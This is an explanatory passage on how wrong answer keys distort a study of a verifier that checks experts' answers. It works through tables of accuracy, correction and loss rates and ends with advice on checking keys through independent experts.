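Suppose whoever wrote the key to the invented question also read the liver panel, and so recorded that the drug raises the protein level when it actually lowers it. If these are the only two possible answers, grading with this key marks every correct answer wrong and every incorrect answer right.

| Expert's answer | What the verifier does | What really happens | How the faulty key scores it |
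|---|---|---|---|
| "Lowers" (right) | Accepts it | A right answer stays right | A missed error |
| "Lowers" (right) | Changes it to "raises" | A right answer is lost | A correction |
| "Raises" (wrong) | Accepts it | A missed error | A right answer stays right |
| "Raises" (wrong) | Changes it to "lowers" | A correction | A right answer is lost |

In the first row, the expert and the verifier are both right, and the key counts both as wrong.

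Even a few faulty keys can distort the results. In the earlier worked example, the workflow raises an expert's accuracy from 80% to 85.7%. Suppose that every question has two possible answers and one key in ten, chosen at random, is wrong.

| | Sound keys | One key in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 80% | 74% |
| Final accuracy | 85.7% | 78.6% |
| Gain in points | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Correction rate | 52.5% | 38.2% |
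| Loss rate | 6.0% | 7.3% |

The expert and the verifier both look worse than they are. The apparent break-even accuracy also falls, from about 90% to 84%, so a laboratory might reject a verifier that would help its experts.

The pattern is different for questions with many possible answers. If the key gives the wrong height for a bar, the grader will usually mark both the expert's first answer and the verifier's correction as wrong, so a real correction does not change the score. If one key in ten had such an error, the gain in the example would shrink to about 5.1 points.

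Errors in real answer keys are not random, and some can make a verifier look better than it is. If a model helped write the key, a verifier built on a similar model may make the same mistakes and be marked correct for changing an expert's right answer to a wrong one. If a misleading layout led the key's writer and the expert to make the same mistake, a verifier that catches it is marked wrong.

Researchers should have independent experts answer every question, or a random sample of them, before the study, without seeing the answer key or any model's output. If researchers recheck only the questions where the verifier disagrees with the key, each correction to the key can raise the verifier's score or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Questions that experts can't settle should stay in the data with a label, as in *HLE-Verified*, so that researchers can report the results with and without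 them.
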